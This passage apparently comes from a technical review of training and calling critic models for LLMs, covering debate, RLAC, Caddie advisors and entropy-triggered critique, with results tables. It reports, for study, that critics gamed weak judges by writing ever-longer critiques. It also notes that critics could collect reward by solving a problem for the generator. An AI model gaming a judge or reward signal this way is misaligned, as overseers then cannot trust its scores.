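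A judge that cannot check a critic's claims may reward it for other qualities, such as length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to act as both generator and critic in front of a weaker judge. In early runs the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer solved this, but it kept some critics from explaining complicated faults.

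### Where checking stops

A test covers only the behaviour it exercises, so passing a generated test was weak evidence in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. Qiu and Gill add that the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified don't fully measure whether code is easy to maintain or changes more than it should. Tests can also be wrong. Debates about programs from BigCodeBench, another collection of coding tasks, showed that some tests did not match the written requirements, and Elasky and colleagues built a corrected version of the benchmark. Some work has no ready-made test. *ExecuCritic* (2026), which trains critics on the results of running code, gives documentation and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) as examples.

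Verifying quotations leaves a similar gap, because the check in the story debates confirmed that the words were in the story but not that they supported the debater's answer. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was that the debater defending the right answer had argued poorly, usually because it had quoted the wrong passages. Khan and colleagues also note that a model may know things it cannot cite, and that nobody has shown the method works when the evidence is spread over a whole scientific literature.

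Matching words is a poor check even for something as structured as a tool call. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that 51% of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation, but not as the answer to the relevant question. Checking is harder when the tool call contains prose. If a user asks an agent to send an email about some subject, the Latent Critic flags the subject line and body as unsupported, although a person might be happy with both. Locating unsupported passages in free text remains an open problem.

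A critic can still show evidence of some faults in prose. In the advertisement for the house, it could quote the two sentences that repeat each other, or show that the new version had lost the detail about the roof. It has no similar evidence that the opening is dull.

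## Training critics and calling them selectively

A developer who can't change the task can still improve the balance between the errors a critic fixes and those it introduces. They can train the critic to find real faults, which requires some signal that distinguishes good criticism from bad. They can also call the critic only when the first answer is probably wrong, which requires an easy way to tell when the generator needs help.

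### Training a critic against a validator

*RLAC* (2025), short for "reinforcement learning with adversarial critic", trains a generator and a critic against each other. The method is for free-form answers that have to meet many requirements at once, such as a biography in which every claim should be true or a program that should handle every input. Checking every requirement is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program, so the critic chooses what to check:

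1. The generator writes several answers to the same task.
2. For each answer, the critic names the fault it considers most likely, such as a false claim or an input that breaks the program.
3. A validator outside both models checks that one fault. If the fault is real, the answer scores 0, and otherwise it scores 1.
4. Training moves the generator towards answers that scored 1 and away from those that scored 0.
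5. The critic names several possible faults for each answer. Training moves it towards the ones the validator confirmed and away from the rest.

The objective comes from a small piece of algebra. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) be 1 if answer *a* to task *s* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it does not. An answer is fully correct when *R* is 1 for every requirement, which is the same as its lowest *R* being 1. Training therefore needs only the requirement with the lowest *R*, and the critic's job is to find it:

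max over generators, min over critics, of E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *c*)]

Here E is the average over tasks, answers and the critic's choices. The shortcut is exact only if the critic finds a failed requirement whenever one exists. A real critic misses some failures, and a flawed answer then earns the full reward.

For biographies, the validator first checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, so the critic can't earn rewards by attributing invented errors to the generator. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who were not in the training set:

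| Training | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share of facts correct | Fact checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Learned reward model, no fact checks | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check of every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check of the claims the critic chose | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic mainly reduced the number of checks. With less than a fifth of the lookups, it matched the accuracy of checking everything, and the two-point lead is small for a test on 50 people. After training, the generator runs without the critic, so the critic adds no calls and can't make an answer worse.

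For code, the critic writes a test input, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. With this training, the average score over nine benchmark columns rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one 7B model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training on all the available tests reached 52.3 and 55.9. *RLAC* reports 97.5% fewer test runs than that method, but it also trained on 2,000 problems, compared with about 22,000 for the other method. Per problem, the reduction is closer to a factor of four.

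The reference solutions are a weak point. A 7B model wrote them, and the researchers kept those that passed nearly all the original tests. But the critic looks for inputs that the original tests did not cover, and nobody had checked the reference solutions on those. If a reference solution is wrong on one of those inputs, training penalizes a correct program and rewards the critic for a false objection.

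### Fixed and trained critics

*RLAC* also trained generators against a fixed critic. In code, this critic became less useful as the generator learned to avoid the faults it tested for. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator reached 92.1% on HumanEval with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two of the benchmark's 164 problems.

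The comparison on biographies is less favourable to the trained critic than the paper's summary suggests. With Qwen3-4B, the fixed critic produced a slightly higher share of correct facts:

| Critic | Correct facts | False facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Trained critic, random validator verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

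The generator facing the fixed critic wrote fewer facts, which left it fewer chances to make errors. With the trained critic, the generator wrote almost four more correct facts per biography, but also one more false claim. Most readers would prefer that, but a publisher that cares only about avoiding errors might not.

The last row shows how much the method depends on the validator. By the sixteenth round, the validator found nothing wrong with about 60% of the claims that the trained critic disputed and about 81% of those that the fixed critic disputed. The trained critic was wrong this often partly because the generator was making fewer errors by then. Without a reliable check, most of the trained critic's objections would have penalized the generator for true statements.

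### Training a critic on task outcomes

Some tasks have no checkable list of faults but do have a clear ending, such as a question answered correctly or a household chore finished. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, used that ending to train a critic for generators that work in many steps. Their method, called Caddie, leaves the generator unchanged:

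1. The generator starts a task, and the procedure stops it at a random step.
2. The critic reads the work so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and advice.
3. The generator continues from the same point 16 times, once with each critique.
4. Critiques that led to success earn more reward than the others, and training updates only the critic.

In use, the generator decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. The critic was a small model, Qwen3-4B, and it trained by advising another copy of itself. MuSiQue questions require a model to combine facts from two to four passages. The generator searches either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. The figures are success rates in percent:

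| Task and generator | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained Qwen3-4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 23.8 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| MuSiQue (supplied), Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| MuSiQue (supplied), Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| MuSiQue (supplied), Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| MuSiQue (Wikipedia), Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7 | 23.7 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
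| MuSiQue (Wikipedia), Kimi K3 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 26.3 |

Kimi K3, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, was an unreliable critic without training for the role. On MuSiQue it lowered the scores of both stronger generators, even when it advised a copy of itself. The trained 4B critic helped generators it had not advised during training, although its gain for Qwen3.8-27B with Wikipedia was within the margin of error.

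Critics trained on MuSiQue also improved results on some other tasks. The critic trained with Wikipedia raised average success on web research and on customer service for a shop and an airline, for both generators tested. With Qwen3.8-27B, it raised success on the shop tasks from 50.3% to 58.1%, although the untrained Kimi K3 critic did slightly better, at 59.7%. The critic trained on supplied passages lowered the same generator's success on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%. These test sets had only 20 to 64 tasks each.

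Generators that asked for advice mostly asked once. This is weak evidence that they ask when they need help, because the prompts for MuSiQue and ALFWorld urged them to ask at least once. In research and customer service, runs with advice succeeded more often than runs of the same tasks without a critic. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that this comparison is not causal, since the generator chose when to ask. The success rates over all tasks avoid this problem because they include runs in which the generator never asked.

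The most useful advice depended on the generator. In web research, the 4B model gained most from advice on what else to search for, because it tended to stop too early. Qwen3.8-27B gained most from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. Timing also mattered, since forcing a single critique on Qwen3-4B at the third step gave a success rate of 17.8%, while forcing it at the fourth gave 30.9%.

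Training the generator works about as well as training the critic. Direct training raised Qwen3-4B's score on MuSiQue with supplied passages to 49.7%, slightly more than the 46.9% it reached without that training but with the critic. A new critic trained to advise the improved generator raised the score further, to 63.6%. Training only the critic makes the most sense when the developer can't modify the generator, as with a model sold as a service.

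Polezhaev and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable for short, self-contained problems such as school mathematics, because the critic can earn its reward by solving the problem and telling the generator to copy the answer. The critic would then act as a second generator, and its criticism would be of little use to a model that can already solve the problem.

### Verdicts as training rewards

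When neither a fact check nor a clear outcome is available, the training reward might come from a model judge that reads a critique first. Elasky and colleagues tested debate before a weaker judge with this use in mind. They measured only the verdicts' accuracy and trained no model on them, so whether better verdicts produce better generators remains untested.

Their counts give each critic's detection and false rejection rates:

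| Critic | Task | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | logic puzzles | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | logic puzzles | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | code | 73% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | code | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | code | 63% | 16% |

These critics were more lenient than suspicious. When they accepted a wrong solution, they had usually checked it using the proposer's interpretation of the problem. In a trial debate on a mathematics problem about giving sweets to 25 students, the proposer interpreted the question in a way that gave an answer of 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and accepted this interpretation, but the official answer was different.

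Invented objections were rare on the logic puzzles and more common in code. In one case, a program for a tournament problem passed all ten tests, but the critic claimed it printed −1 where 3 was correct. The critic had traced the code by hand and left out the line that reduces a counter in each round. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace looks plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program, while the worked examples in a logic puzzle quickly expose an invented rule. Their account relies on one model's reading of the transcripts, which no human checked.

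Even in the three pairings where debate helped, a generator trained on the verdicts would often be rewarded for wrong answers. After a full debate, the judges still accepted 22% of the wrong solutions with Gemini, 33% with the larger Qwen pair and 47% with Claude. These errors matter more than occasional false rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the generator to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

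A critic helped a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate on code fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better without a critic. Skipping the speeches saved money and barely affected accuracy. For the Claude pair, judging each logic puzzle cost about $1.55 with a full debate, $0.76 with only the critic's first statement and $0.43 with no critic, not counting the cost of writing the solution.

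Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for checks that a judge can carry out, such as a specific input that breaks the program, and leaving critics free to agree. They also advise developers to use a small labelled sample to test whether the critic is better than the judge before adopting debate.

### Debating only when votes disagree

A developer can also call the critic less often instead of training it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tested whether a signal that takes little compute can identify the questions on which debate will help. It compared a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a seven-call debate between two agents with a moderator. Each procedure could generate at most 960 tokens per question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B.

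On 300 MuSiQue questions, the procedures succeeded on different questions. Someone who always knew which of the three would be right could have gained about 14 points over the best single procedure with either model. The study looked for that knowledge in the three votes, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of trouble. The table follows from its counts:

| Model | Three votes | Vote was right | Right answers damaged by debate | Wrong answers repaired by debate |
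|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | all agree | 66 of 127 | 18 (27%) | 17 (28%) |
| Llama | two agree | 43 of 99 | 17 (40%) | 14 (25%) |
| Llama | all differ | 12 of 74 | 2 (17%) | 16 (26%) |
| Ministral | all agree | 72 of 98 | 8 (11%) | 5 (19%) |
| Ministral | two agree | 57 of 109 | 16 (28%) | 8 (15%) |
| Ministral | all differ | 18 of 93 | 9 (50%) | 14 (19%) |

The chance of repairing a wrong answer was about the same regardless of how the votes split. Debate did better than voting only when all three votes differed, mainly because the vote was then usually wrong and there were few right answers to lose. Ministral still lost half of the few it had. Disagreement is therefore useful for estimating baseline accuracy, which determines whether critique helps, but not for identifying the errors that debate can fix.

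Most of the useful debates were on questions where the votes showed no clear sign of error. With Llama, 31 of the 47 repairs (66%) came when at least two votes agreed, and 17 (36%) came when all three did. The abstract mistakenly gives 66% as the share with unanimous votes. No rule based on disagreement could find the unanimous cases, because three matching votes show no disagreement even when the answer is wrong.

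Debating only when all three votes differ beat the best single procedure by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance. More elaborate rules that also used the length of the question did no better. The simple rule is cheaper than debating every question. At the study's prices, 10,000 questions cost about $13 with voting and $32 with debate. Voting on all of them and debating the quarter on which Llama's votes all differ would cost about $21. The study estimates $16, but that figure is based on 3.6 calls per question, while three votes plus a seven-call debate on a quarter of the questions average 4.75.

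A short self-critique also failed as a signal. On the 127 questions where Llama's votes agreed, it had to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change or keep it. Llama changed its answer every time, including the 66 times it had been right. It may change its answer whenever it is challenged, or the request for a reason may have made it more likely to output the word "change". The study did not run the obvious control of asking for a reason the answer might be right.

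### Critique at uncertain steps

In long tasks, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, but a critique at every step is expensive. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, call the critic only at steps where the generator seems unsure. At each step the environment lists the valid actions, such as "open the fridge", and the generator assigns each a probability. The procedure calculates a score:

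*S* = normalised entropy + 1 if the two best actions are nearly tied

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when one action has all the probability, to 1, when all actions are equally likely. A near tie means the most likely action is less than about 1.2 times as probable as the second. The critic is called when *S* exceeds 0.4, so a near tie alone is enough to trigger a call. The generator then takes the action the critic suggests. In most tests the critic is the same model with different instructions.

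Park and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a critique is worthwhile when the chance of an error, times the chance that the critic corrects it, times the value of the correction, exceeds the cost of the call. They leave out the chance that the critic replaces a right action with a wrong one, which is the damage term in the break-even arithmetic. They also treat the generator's probabilities as its real chances of being right. A confidently wrong generator therefore gets no critique, the same problem that arises with a unanimous wrong vote.

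On ALFWorld, success with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 24.6% to 78.3%. That figure includes a second change, because after every ten successes the procedure fine-tuned the generator on its successful runs. The table separates the two. Each cell gives the success rate and the tokens per task:

| Set-up | ALFWorld | BabyAI-Text (grid world) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, no fine-tuning | 24.6%, 55k | 36.0%, 55k | 11.0%, 12k |
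| Fine-tuning, no critic | 30.2%, 57k | 40.8%, 56k | 15.3%, 12k |
| Fine-tuning, critic at every step | 74.2%, 341k | 67.2%, 438k | 32.1%, 84k |
| Fine-tuning, critic at uncertain steps | 78.3%, 56k | 70.0%, 78k | 37.0%, 9k |

Most of the gain came from having a critic at all, and calling it selectively kept that gain with a fraction of the compute. The critic barely raised the total token count on ALFWorld, probably because successful runs were shorter, which offset the critic's own tokens. The third row is for an earlier method with a different kind of critic, so it doesn't isolate the effect of when the critic is called.

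Park and colleagues also removed the rule from their own system and got inconsistent results on whether constant critique does harm. With the critic active at every step, success on ALFWorld was 62.0% in one test and 74.8% in another that appears to use the same set-up, so selective critique was ahead by either 16 points or 3.5. The reduction in critiques is more certain, from 14.7 per task to 2.6.

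A stronger generator gained less from the critic. Qwen2.5-14B solved 77.2% of the ALFWorld tasks alone and 82.1% with selective critique and fine-tuning. In one test run of the 7B model, calls to the critic fell from 2.85 to 1.10 per task as fine-tuning improved the generator. Similarly, the critic in Anthropic's app-building experiment became overhead once a better model was available.

### Applying these methods to open-ended tasks

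Free text often lacks the signals that these methods use. *RLAC* suggests stories as a future application. A validator could confirm that a character's eye colour changes between chapters, but it would have no fact to check if the critic called the ending predictable. A developer could use a model judge as the validator, but training would then push the generator towards whatever that judge favours, such as longer text.

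Training on outcomes requires a quick result and the ability to restart from the same point many times. A web search or a text game allows both. For the house advertisement in the earlier example, the outcome might be the sale, which comes weeks later, happens once and depends on much besides the wording.

Disagreement between samples is not a useful confidence signal for fiction, because sampled stories almost never match and the rule would call for debate almost every time. Probabilities over a list of actions have a similar limit. On WebShop, Park and colleagues applied their rule only to the buttons and links on a page, not to search queries, which the generator could word in any way.

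The quality of the first draft may be a more practical signal, since weak drafts gained the most from critique in several of the experiments on open-ended work. A developer could score each draft against written criteria and call the critic only for drafts below a threshold. Scoring would take an extra model call per draft, and it would need a more reliable method than having the generator rate its own work.
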